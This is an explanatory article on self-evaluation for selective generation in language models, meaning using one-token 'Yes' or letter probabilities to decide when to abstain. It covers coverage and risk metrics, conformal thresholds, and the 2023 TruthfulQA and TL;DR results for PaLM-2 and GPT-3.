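# Self-evaluation for selective generation in large language models

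## Answering only when confident: selective classification and its extension to free text

Self-evaluation for selective generation is a way of deciding whether a system should show a user what a language model has written or reply "I don't know" instead. Ren, Zhao and colleagues at Google proposed it in December 2023 in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The model writes several answers to a question, then judges them by answering a multiple-choice or yes/no question. The probability of that one-token reply (a token is a word or a piece of one) becomes a confidence score. The system outputs the answer if the score is high enough and otherwise abstains. The method needs no retraining, only extra calls to the model and access to its token probabilities.

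### Coverage and selective risk

The option to abstain long predates language models. It comes from classification, where a system picks one label from a fixed list for each input. A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier f, which picks the label, with a selection rule g, which outputs 1 to return the label and 0 to withhold it. In practice, g nearly always compares a confidence score with a threshold. The score need not be a probability, but it should be higher when the label is more likely to be right.

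Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the abstention rate is the remainder. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}.$$

C. K. Chow studied rejection in character recognition in 1957 and, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), derived an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and reject rates. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's model as assigning penalties to mistakes and abstentions. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for an abstention, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of a mistake is below 20%. This assumes that one knows the probabilities and can specify the penalties.

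El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its current vocabulary and asked what trade-off between risk and coverage is achievable. They studied the case in which some classifier in a known family is always right. A system can then avoid errors entirely by rejecting every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. For a finite family, the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples, but for an infinite family, even linear classifiers, some distributions can force the system to reject everything. They also remark that this optimal rule is not a threshold on a soft score, so the usual thresholds are a heuristic.

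The largest output of a classifier's final layer is a good heuristic for confidence. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used it as the confidence score for trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network had an error rate of about 6.5% on the full test set. With a threshold aimed at 1% error, it answered 78.6% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92%.

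A small invented example shows the mechanics. A model has answered ten questions, and someone has marked the answers:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Answering everything gives an error rate of 40%. With a threshold of 0.70, the system answers five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. With a threshold of 0.40, it answers eight and gets two wrong, for 80% coverage and 25% risk. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate, but not always. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.50 discards only one right answer, so selective risk rises to two in seven, about 29%. Such increases matter for the guarantees discussed later.

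In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use a ceiling on the accuracy that any score can achieve at each coverage. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, a perfect score ranks those inputs first, so accuracy is 100% up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. In the example, a is 60%. The scores reach the ceiling at 80% coverage, where accuracy is 75%, but fall below it at 50% coverage because of the wrong answer with a score of 0.80.

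An error rate is close to meaningless without its coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at matched coverage. Moving a threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage, whereas a model trained to refuse gives a single point, so the two should be compared at that point's coverage.

### Calibration and ranking

The word "calibrated" causes much confusion in this literature. Strictly, it means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. With two bins split at 0.5, the seven higher answers in the example have an average score of 0.78 and are right 71% of the time,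 while the three lower ones average 0.32 and are right 33% of the time. This gives a low ECE of 0.05.

Ranking is a separate property, measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and random scores would give 50% on average. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them, so AUROC is 83%.

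Halving every score puts all ten answers in the lower bin, with an average score of 0.32 although 60% of them are right, so ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.28. AUROC is still 83% because the ranking of the answers has not changed. A threshold of 0.35 accepts the same five answers that 0.70 did before, with the same 20% risk. Conversely, giving all ten answers a score of 0.60 reduces ECE to zero but makes the score useless for abstention, because no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

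So a system needs only the ranking, and no labels, to abstain at a chosen coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, set the threshold for coverage c at the 100(1 − c) percentile of the scores on a fresh batch of unlabelled inputs. By their formula, a thousand inputs put the true coverage within about four percentage points of the target with 95% probability. The batch has to be fresh. When they set thresholds on the training data instead, a standard network with a 75% target covered only 64% of the test data.

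Real models show something like the all-0.60 case, in a milder form. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a small Qwen model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths problems and could solve 81.8% of the set. These rates nearly match, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, decided correctly on 87.8% of the problems.

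Rabanser and Papernot conclude that recalibrating a score after training does little for abstention. In their image experiments, temperature scaling (dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities) reduced ECE but left the distance to the ceiling largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance more, because averaging changes the order in which inputs are ranked. Temperature scaling can also change the order slightly, but only when there are three or more labels.

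Ren and colleagues accordingly evaluate their scores by AUROC, which they call Calibration-AUC, rather than ECE. Some of their scores are not probabilities, so ECE would not apply to them. They also plot the accuracy of the remaining answers against the abstention rate and report the area under that curve as Selective-AUC. Both metrics are useful because AUROC does not determine the risk at a given coverage. If we reorder the ten answers so that five right ones come first, then the four wrong ones, then the last right one, AUROC is again 20 out of 24, but the risk at 50% coverage is zero instead of 20%.

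### Thresholds with an error guarantee

A system can rank its answers to decide which to drop first. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ability to rank errors does not by itself certify an error rate for the answers that remain. Certifying one requires labelled examples.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure is the simplest to follow. It fixes a threshold and counts the errors among the examples the classifier accepts from a labelled sample it has not seen. It then uses the binomial distribution to find the largest true error rate that could plausibly produce so few errors. If the classifier accepts 100 examples and makes no errors, for instance, the 95% upper bound is about 3%. The procedure searches for the threshold with the most coverage whose bound stays under the target error rate.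 Because it tries several thresholds, it splits the permitted chance of failure among them. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage, counting an image as correct if its true label was among the network's five best guesses.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, brought a different tool, conformal risk control, to language models. They start from n calibration questions with known answers. The loss on a question is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss at threshold λ, and α the error limit that the user wants. The rule picks the smallest threshold for which

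$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Adding 1/(n+1) amounts to assuming that the system will get the next, unseen question wrong. With n = 500 and α = 10%, the number of wrong answers plus one must not exceed 50.1, so the threshold may let through at most 49 wrong answers. Simple counting would allow 50. The guarantee therefore lowers the limit by only one answer, far less than a confidence interval would. It is also weaker than a confidence interval, because it holds on average over possible calibration sets, and the rate of wrong answers may exceed α for any particular set. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability.

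The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the ones the system declined. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.70 lets through one wrong answer, which is 10% of the questions but 20% of the answers given. A system that answers one question in five and gets half of those wrong would also meet a 10% limit, but few users would call it reliable. The bound also assumes exchangeable data, meaning that swapping calibration questions with later ones would not change the statistics, so a threshold set on trivia questions has no guarantee for medical ones.

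The same rule can't be applied directly to selective risk because it relies on a loss that never rises as the threshold goes up. The number of wrong answers let through never rises, but selective risk can, as the step from 0.40 to 0.50 showed. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the rule can fail arbitrarily badly on such losses, and proves a looser bound for selective classification. How loose the bound is depends on how many ranked examples the threshold moves past when a single calibration example is removed. A score that ranks well should keep that movement small, so ranking matters for the guarantee as well as for coverage.

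Other 2026 work controls selective risk with confidence bounds, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, compute an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold, and keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the method marks the target as unattainable. They tested it on seven open models with the TriviaQA benchmark, scoring confidence by how much ten sampled answers agreed in meaning. Qwen2.5-3B was wrong on 16.3% of all the questions. With a 10% target, it answered 52% of them and was wrong on 8.6% of those it answered. With a 5% target, no threshold qualified in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and in the other splits the model answered only about 24% of the questions.

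Their theorem divides the permitted chance of failure among thresholds fixed in advance, but their published algorithm tests every calibration score at the full permitted chance and keeps the most permissive score that passes. *I-CALM* (2026) warns about this sort of scan, because an interval that is valid at one threshold is no longer valid for a threshold chosen after looking at many. The measured error rates are therefore probably better evidence than the theorem, and they mostly stayed under target. One exception was Vicuna-13B on a commonsense benchmark, where the error rate averaged 5.5% against a 5% target in the few splits where the algorithm found a threshold.

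In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) answer more questions by accepting an error guarantee that holds only in the limit of a large calibration set. Their method adds 1 − α for each accepted wrong answer, subtracts α for each accepted right one, and requires that the total not be positive. At α = 10%, this allows at most one wrong answer for every nine right ones. With a target error rate of 15%, the method answered 46.2% of the questions in the conversational dataset CoQA, with an average error rate of 14.3%. Its coverage was about six percentage points higher than a conservative confidence bound allowed.

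### What free text changes

Selective generation applies the same scheme to free text. The system outputs the answer if its score clears the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. The thresholding method carries over unchanged because it needs only a score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, though both are harder to get for free text.

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so checking its label against the key is easy. Free text is harder to check because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and some questions have several right answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give the example of a request to name a European capital, where London is as good as Paris. They use a match function, which takes the question and two responses and returns 1 if the responses are equally correct. For short answers, they count how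 many of the reference answer's words appear in the response. For long answers, a language model rates the similarity from 1 to 10, and a cut-off on that rating determines whether the responses match.

Correctness thus becomes a judgement with its own error rate, and every guarantee above depends on that judgement. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. Their bound therefore applies to how often answers fail that test, which is not quite the same as how often they are false. Lin and Dong add that one must fix the correctness rule before calibration and not change it afterwards. Otherwise the threshold and the reported error rate use different definitions of correctness.

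The score is the other difficulty. A classifier's final layer gives one number per label. A language model gives a probability for each token given the tokens before it, and the obvious way to score a whole answer is to multiply them. For a question x and an answer y of l tokens, the logarithm of this sequence likelihood is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x).$$

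No token probability exceeds 1, so adding tokens to an answer can lower their product but never raise it. If each token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. A wrong one-token answer with probability 0.5 would outrank the twenty-token one. The likelihood also covers only one exact wording. Even when a model puts nearly all its probability on answers that state the same fact, that probability may be split among many phrasings, so each one scores low.

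The usual repair is to average the log-probabilities instead of adding them up:

$$\log \bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(y^t \mid y^1 \dots y^{t-1}, x).$$

The five-token and twenty-token answers now score the same. But averaging can hide a low probability on the token that matters. Suppose a twenty-token sentence states a surname in one token with probability 0.2, and the other nineteen tokens each have probability 0.99. Its average per-token probability (the geometric mean) is 0.91, slightly higher than that of a sentence with 0.9 throughout, despite the low probability of the surname. Ren and colleagues found that both versions of the score ranked answers poorly, so they instead had the model judge a finished answer and used the probability of a single token in that judgement.

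## How the method turns a free-text answer into a one-token question

A one-token reply avoids both faults of the sequence likelihood, because all replies have the same length and a label such as "B" stands for a whole answer, however it is worded. Ren and colleagues either list the sampled answers under letters and ask the model for the best one, or show it a single answer and ask whether that answer is correct. Both formats work only if the probabilities of these replies carry information about correctness.

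### Evidence that one-token probabilities are informative

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found good support for this assumption in base models, which are trained only to predict text. They tested four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large, varied set of tasks, the probabilities that the largest models gave to each letter were close to how often that letter was correct. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. The model has to see the options before it chooses, or the problem of different wordings returns.

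They then showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. Half the proposals were correct answers from existing tests and half were wrong options picked at random. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

Results were weaker when the model had written the proposed answer itself. The probability it then gives to "true" is called P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples tend to be borderline cases for that model, or that the model is overconfident about them. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them, which fits the first explanation. With 20 examples in the prompt, P(True) became reasonably well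 calibrated, but AUROC improved less. Abstention needs only the ranking of answers, so poor calibration without examples is a smaller problem here.

Why should a model trained to predict text be calibrated at all? Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the favoured answer on those questions would reduce the model's prediction loss, which is what pretraining minimises. Training should therefore have made this correction already, if it was easy to learn. Formally, they group all possible outputs z by meaning. If k* is the group with the most probability and q is that probability, a correction has the form

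$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(q)\,\mathbb{1}[z \in k^*]},$$

where τ is any function from confidence levels to numbers between −1 and 1. Going from 70% to 60% takes a τ of about −0.44. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such correction lowers its loss. That pretraining finds all the easy corrections is an assumption, which they support with partial proofs and experiments.

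According to this theory, a correction is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed over the groups. A one-letter reply should meet this condition almost automatically, because the first token is the whole answer. The theory also requires questions that resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and one of the two datasets Ren and colleagues used. Kadavath and colleagues nevertheless found good calibration on TruthfulQA when the options had letters, so the theory's conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

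Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on trivia and maths. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, often made them overconfident when it used reinforcement learning or a related method that rewards preferred answers. One model based on Mistral-7B stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised tuning on example responses, but lost its calibration after later preference training. Models also lost their calibration on maths when they used chain-of-thought, or reasoning in writing before answering, because they could not predict their final answers in advance. With this method, base models were underconfident on school-level problems, where the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only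 a modest share of the samples.

This sampling-based confidence measures how often a model's answers agree with one another. Unlike P(True), it does not involve asking the model whether an answer is correct, so its failure after instruction tuning does not establish that P(True) also fails.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the one-token probabilities directly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The average ECE of the letter probabilities was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.22 for the tuned versions in their usual chat format. The average ECE of P(True) rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Most of the increase for the letter probabilities came from the tuning itself rather than the chat format.

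Such miscalibration need not affect the ranking. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an assistant model's calibration on three tests with a single temperature of 2.5. Temperature scaling does not change the ranking on a true/false question, so the miscalibration it corrects would not have mattered for abstention. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious problem in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. Many of the instruction-tuned models they tested put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was right, and many gave P(True) values near 1 to almost everything. Recalibration cannot restore information that the scores have lost. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out. However, Müller and colleagues measured calibration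 rather than ranking, and scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 can still rank two answers correctly.

### Choosing among the samples by letter

The multiple-choice form had a close precedent in robotics. Five months earlier, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Allen Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had described KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The selective generation paper, led by Jie Ren, credits this work. Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter. A language model proposes four different next steps. The system labels them A to D, adds "an option not listed here" as E, and asks the model for a letter. It keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold set by conformal prediction on 400 labelled scenarios. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it; otherwise it asks a person. The letters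 were meant to avoid the same length problem as in selective generation.

Ren and colleagues' version for question answering is called Sample and Select. The model samples n answers ŷ₁ … ŷₙ to a question x, and the system removes duplicates and gives each answer a letter c₁ … cₙ. The next prompt contains the question and the lettered list, C, and asks the model to choose. The system outputs the answer whose letter gets the highest probability, and the confidence score is the logarithm of that probability:

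$$r = \arg\max_{i \le n}\; p(c_i \mid x, C), \qquad s_{\text{select}} = \log p(c_r \mid x, C).$$

This score has three known weaknesses. One is position bias, a tendency to prefer certain letters or places in the list whatever the answers say. If a model favours A, a mediocre answer listed first gets a higher score than it would have got in third place. Averaging over every possible ordering σ of the list removes the effect:

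$$\bar p(\hat y_i) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} p\big(c_{\sigma(i)} \mid x, C_\sigma\big).$$

Here $c_{\sigma(i)}$ is the letter that answer i receives in ordering σ. Ren and colleagues tested this remedy, which takes 24 prompts for four answers. Four prompts, one for each rotation of the list, would put each answer under each letter once, but would not balance which answers appear next to each other. In their long-answer tests, Müller and colleagues ask about each answer separately instead of using a list.

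Another weakness is that several of a model's own answers can be right, whereas exam questions normally have one correct option. The letter probabilities must sum to one, so two equally good answers can get at most 0.5 each. This doesn't affect the choice of answer, since any of the right ones will do, but it distorts comparisons between questions. A question with several good answers gets a low score for its best answer and may fall below the threshold. Removing exact duplicates helps a little, but paraphrases can still split the probability. KnowNo reduces this problem by prompting for options that differ in meaning.

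Taking the logarithm does not help with splitting, because it does not change the ranking of the answers. A remedy has to use different information. It can either add up the probabilities of all the acceptable answers, which requires knowing which ones those are, or ask about one answer on its own.

The remaining weakness is that the model must choose among its own samples. When it does not know the answer, all the samples may be wrong, but the probabilities of their letters still sum to one. A wrong answer that looks more plausible than the others can then get a high score.

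### A none-of-the-above option

Ren and colleagues give the model a way to reject the whole list by adding "None of the above" under one more letter, $c_{n+1}$. With C⁺ for the longer list, the confidence score is now the negative of that letter's probability:

$$s_{\text{none}} = -\,p(c_{n+1} \mid x, C^{+}).$$

The system still selects the highest-scoring real answer, even if "None of the above" has a higher probability. The extra option serves only as a warning, and the system uses the threshold to decide whether to abstain.

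Kadavath and colleagues' results make the "none of the above" option a surprising choice. When they replaced the last option in multiple-choice tests with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell markedly. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples did not improve its performance. A system that abstained only when this option scored highest would abstain too rarely.

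The same bias does less harm when the probability is used as a warning signal. If a model always gives the option a tenth of the probability it should, lists of bad answers still get higher values than lists of good ones, and $s_{\text{none}}$ ranks the questions just as well. The designs also differ, because Kadavath and colleagues removed an option that might have been correct, whereas Ren and colleagues keep all the sampled answers and add to them. The earlier finding is a good reason not to read the probability literally, but it does not rule out using it to rank questions.

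### Judging one answer at a time

Sample and Eval uses the yes/no form. For each sampled answer, the prompt gives the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The system outputs the answer with the highest probability of "Yes":

$$r = \arg\max_{i \le n}\; p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat y_i), \qquad s_{\text{eval}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat y_r).$$

This is P(True) with slightly different wording. It avoids splitting probability between right answers, because two of them can both score 0.9. It also avoids forcing a choice when every answer is bad, because they can all score 0.1. Position bias matters less too. If the model has a fixed preference for "Yes" over "No", the scores of all answers rise equally and their order doesn't change. In a lettered list, a preference for one letter can favour a good answer on one question and a bad one on the next.

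When the model judges an answer in isolation, it can't compare it with the alternatives, so it may accept a plausible wrong date that it would reject if the right one were also in the prompt. Ren and colleagues therefore also test a version that includes the other candidates in the prompt, with the score $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat y_i, C)$. The idea comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. This helped considerably on short-answer tasks and less on long ones such as writing code or solving maths problems. Their example prompt lists "Thomas Jefferson" twice among the five samples, so it showed the model how often it had given each answer. Ren and colleagues remove duplicates, which discards that information.

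The score also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model whether it was correct. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and about 8 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They recommend moving the answer into the user's message. The rise varied between answers, so it can change their ranking. Some wrong answers that scored near zero in the user's message scored as high as 60% in the assistant's reply, which brings them closer to the right ones. The experiment tested all four options of each exam question, so it measures the effect of apparent authorship rather than how models judge answers they really wrote.

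### The hybrid score

The hybrid method uses the lettered list to choose an answer and the yes/no question to score it. The system

1. samples n answers and lists them under letters, with "None of the above" at the end;
2. asks for a letter, and selects the real answer $\hat y_r$ with the highest probability;
3. records the probability of "None of the above" from the same reply;
4. asks whether $\hat y_r$ is correct, and subtracts the recorded value from the probability of "Yes".

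$$s_{\text{hybrid}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat y_r) - p(c_{n+1} \mid x, C^{+}).$$

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is not a probability.

Two invented questions show how the scores can disagree. Q1 asks what year a small town's bridge opened. The correct answer is 1898, which none of the four samples gives. Q2 asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and both 23 and 29 are correct.

| | Q1 | Q2 |
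| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1893: 0.45 | 23: 0.42 |
| B | 1901: 0.20 | 29: 0.40 |
| C | 1887: 0.10 | 27: 0.10 |
| D | 1910: 0.05 | 21: 0.06 |
| E, none of the above | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| p(Yes) for answer A | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hybrid score | 0.50 | 0.88 |

By letter probability, the wrong answer 1893 ranks above the right answer 23, at 0.45 against 0.42. Taking logarithms gives −0.80 and −0.87, which keeps the same order. With a threshold between the two, the method would output the wrong date and withhold the right number. Without option E, the gap would widen to 0.56 against 0.43 if the other letters kept their proportions. The hybrid score reverses the order, so with any threshold between 0.50 and 0.88, the method would answer Q2 and abstain on Q1.

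In this example, p(Yes) alone would have given the same ranking, and subtracting the none-of-the-above probability only widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.38. The subtraction can change the ranking when the p(Yes) values are closer. For example, an answer with p(Yes) of 0.85 and a none-of-the-above probability of 0.30 scores 0.55, below an answer with 0.80 and 0.05, which scores 0.75.

The model's tendency to avoid "none of the above" could distort the hybrid score's ranking of answers. Rescaling a score doesn't change the ranking it gives on its own, but it can change the ranking once that score is subtracted from another. If the model gave the option only a tenth of those probabilities, the two answers would score 0.82 and about 0.80, and the doubtful one would again rank higher. If a model hardly ever uses the option, the hybrid score is almost the same as p(Yes). Weighting the subtracted term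 could correct for this, but choosing the weight would require labelled examples.

### What the scores cost

All the methods begin by sampling several full answers. With four samples and no duplicates, the number of model calls is as follows.

| Method | Full answers | One-token replies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample and Select, with or without "None of the above" | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sample and Eval, with or without the other candidates shown | 4 | 4 | 8 |
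| Hybrid | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Hybrid, averaged over 24 orderings | 4 | 25 | 29 |

The orderings in the last row keep "None of the above" at the end. If its position also varied, there would be 120 orderings.

Ren and colleagues say self-evaluation adds one or two inference passes. That is accurate for Sample and Select and for the hybrid if the system was going to sample four answers anyway. A system that would otherwise write a single answer also has to generate three more, and for long answers these will probably take more computation than the one-token replies. Confidence based on agreement between samples needs no self-evaluation, but it usually needs more samples. Müller and colleagues drew 10 per prompt, and Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 per question.

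## What the 2023 experiments found

Ren and colleagues tested their scores with Google's PaLM-2 Large on a set of questions and a summarisation task, and with OpenAI's GPT-3 on the questions only. The scores separated good answers from bad ones well only for PaLM-2 on the questions. Self-evaluation was more widely useful for choosing among the samples, where it usually beat likelihood.

### Models, questions and labels

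For each question, the model generated four answers at temperature 1, which means it sampled from its unmodified token probabilities. For GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens. The probability of "None of the above" could therefore be missing, so GPT-3 has no results for the scores that need it. The interface returned no token probabilities for GPT-4, so none of the methods could be used with it.

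The questions come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, aimed at falsehoods that a model is likely to learn from human text. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model of 2021 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts. Ren and colleagues took their labels from GPT-judge, a smaller GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict human verdicts on truthfulness. Its verdicts matched human ones on 90–96% of the answers from models left out of its training.

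The summarisation task used 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The labels came from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) had built this one from T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model. It learned from pairs of summaries that people had compared, and output "Good" for the preferred summary and "Bad" for the other. Its accuracy on held-out human comparisons was 71.34%, where guessing would give 50%, so these labels are much noisier than the TruthfulQA ones.

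### A large ranking gain in one setting

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Calibration-AUC for systems in which a classifier sends the comments it is least sure about to human moderators. Only the order of the uncertainty scores matters in these systems, and Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a traditional calibration measure, did not track the performance of the combined system well. Ren and colleagues adopted Calibration-AUC, so when they write that a score is better calibrated, they mean that it ranks answers better.

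Each cell below gives accuracy and then AUROC, both in percent. Accuracy is the share of selected answers that the labelling model accepts, before any abstention.

| Score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence likelihood | 48.23 / 39.80 | 67.19 / 40.50 | 65.80 / 49.75 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 52.75 / 50.09 | 67.19 / 42.06 | 69.40 / 53.20 |
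| Sample and Select | 58.26 / 53.17 | 72.24 / 47.97 | 70.20 / 46.65 |
| Sample and Select, none of the above | 58.13 / 72.59 | – | 70.80 / 49.54 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 / 73.79 | 67.83 / 48.47 | 68.70 / 52.34 |
| Sample and Eval, candidates shown | 59.00 / 68.78 | 68.48 / 51.36 | 70.20 / 55.19 |
| Hybrid | 58.26 / 73.76 | 72.24 / 51.66 | 70.70 / 52.19 |
| Hybrid, none of the above | 58.14 / 75.34 | – | 70.80 / 52.05 |

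By a standard formula, an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points with 817 questions, and about the same with the 1,000 summaries. An uninformative score could easily land anywhere between 46% and 54% by chance. The best GPT-3 result, 51.66%, is well inside that range, and so is the hybrid's 52.05% on TL;DR. The hybrid's 75.34% with PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA is far outside it, but its lead of 1.5 points over Sample and Eval is too small to establish that the hybrid is the better score.

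In the PaLM-2 results on TruthfulQA, most methods can't be compared directly because each picks its own answers and so ranks a different set. Sample and Select and the plain hybrid can be, because both choose by the same letter probabilities and end up with the same answers. Scoring those answers by letter probability gives an AUROC of 53.17%, while asking the model whether each one is correct raises it to 73.76%. Since the answers are the same, the improvement can't come from picking better ones, and nearly all of the ranking information comes from the extra question.

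Adding a "None of the above" option does almost as well without the extra yes/no question. It raises the AUROC of Sample and Select from 53.17% to 72.59% and leaves accuracy nearly unchanged. This supports the earlier diagnosis that the forced choice causes much of the problem with letter probabilities. A system could therefore get most of the benefit on these questions from a single multiple-choice prompt. Adding the option to the hybrid, which already includes the yes/no question, gains only another 1.6 points.

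Showing the model the other candidates when asking the yes/no question had no consistent effect. AUROC fell by five points for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA but rose by about three in each of the other two settings. On TL;DR, this version had the highest AUROC, 55.19%, which is probably better than chance but would be a weak basis for abstaining.

The accuracy gains are wider than the ranking gains, but uneven. On TruthfulQA, choosing by letter raised accuracy five to six points above length-normalised likelihood for both models. Choosing by the yes/no question gave PaLM-2 a similar gain but GPT-3 only about one point at best. On TL;DR, the largest gain was 1.4 points, about one standard error, and Sample and Eval did slightly worse than length-normalised likelihood. A random pick from the four samples would have been a useful baseline, because likelihood may be an especially bad way to choose an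 answer on TruthfulQA.

Sequence likelihood had an AUROC of about 40% for both models, some five standard errors below chance for PaLM-2. Preferring the less likely answers would have given about 60%. The design of the questions probably contributed. Lin and colleagues designed them so that the false answers would be likely under a model's training data, so a score that rewards likely text should favour wrong answers. Length is another possible cause, since a careful correction usually takes more words than a misconception. Length normalisation brought PaLM-2 up to chance but GPT-3 only to 42.06%, so length is probably not the whole explanation. Because the questions were built to make false answers likely, these results are weak evidence of how likelihood performs on ordinary questions.

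The experiment can't show why GPT-3 failed where PaLM-2 succeeded, because the two models differ in so many ways. The missing option doesn't explain it, since PaLM-2 reached almost 74% without it. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, and later work found that such tuning often damages one-token probabilities. Another is that Lin and colleagues had filtered many of the questions against an earlier GPT-3, which may have left those that related models confidently get wrong. However, GPT-3 was right more often than PaLM-2, which makes the second explanation less convincing.

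### Selective-AUC mixes accuracy with ranking

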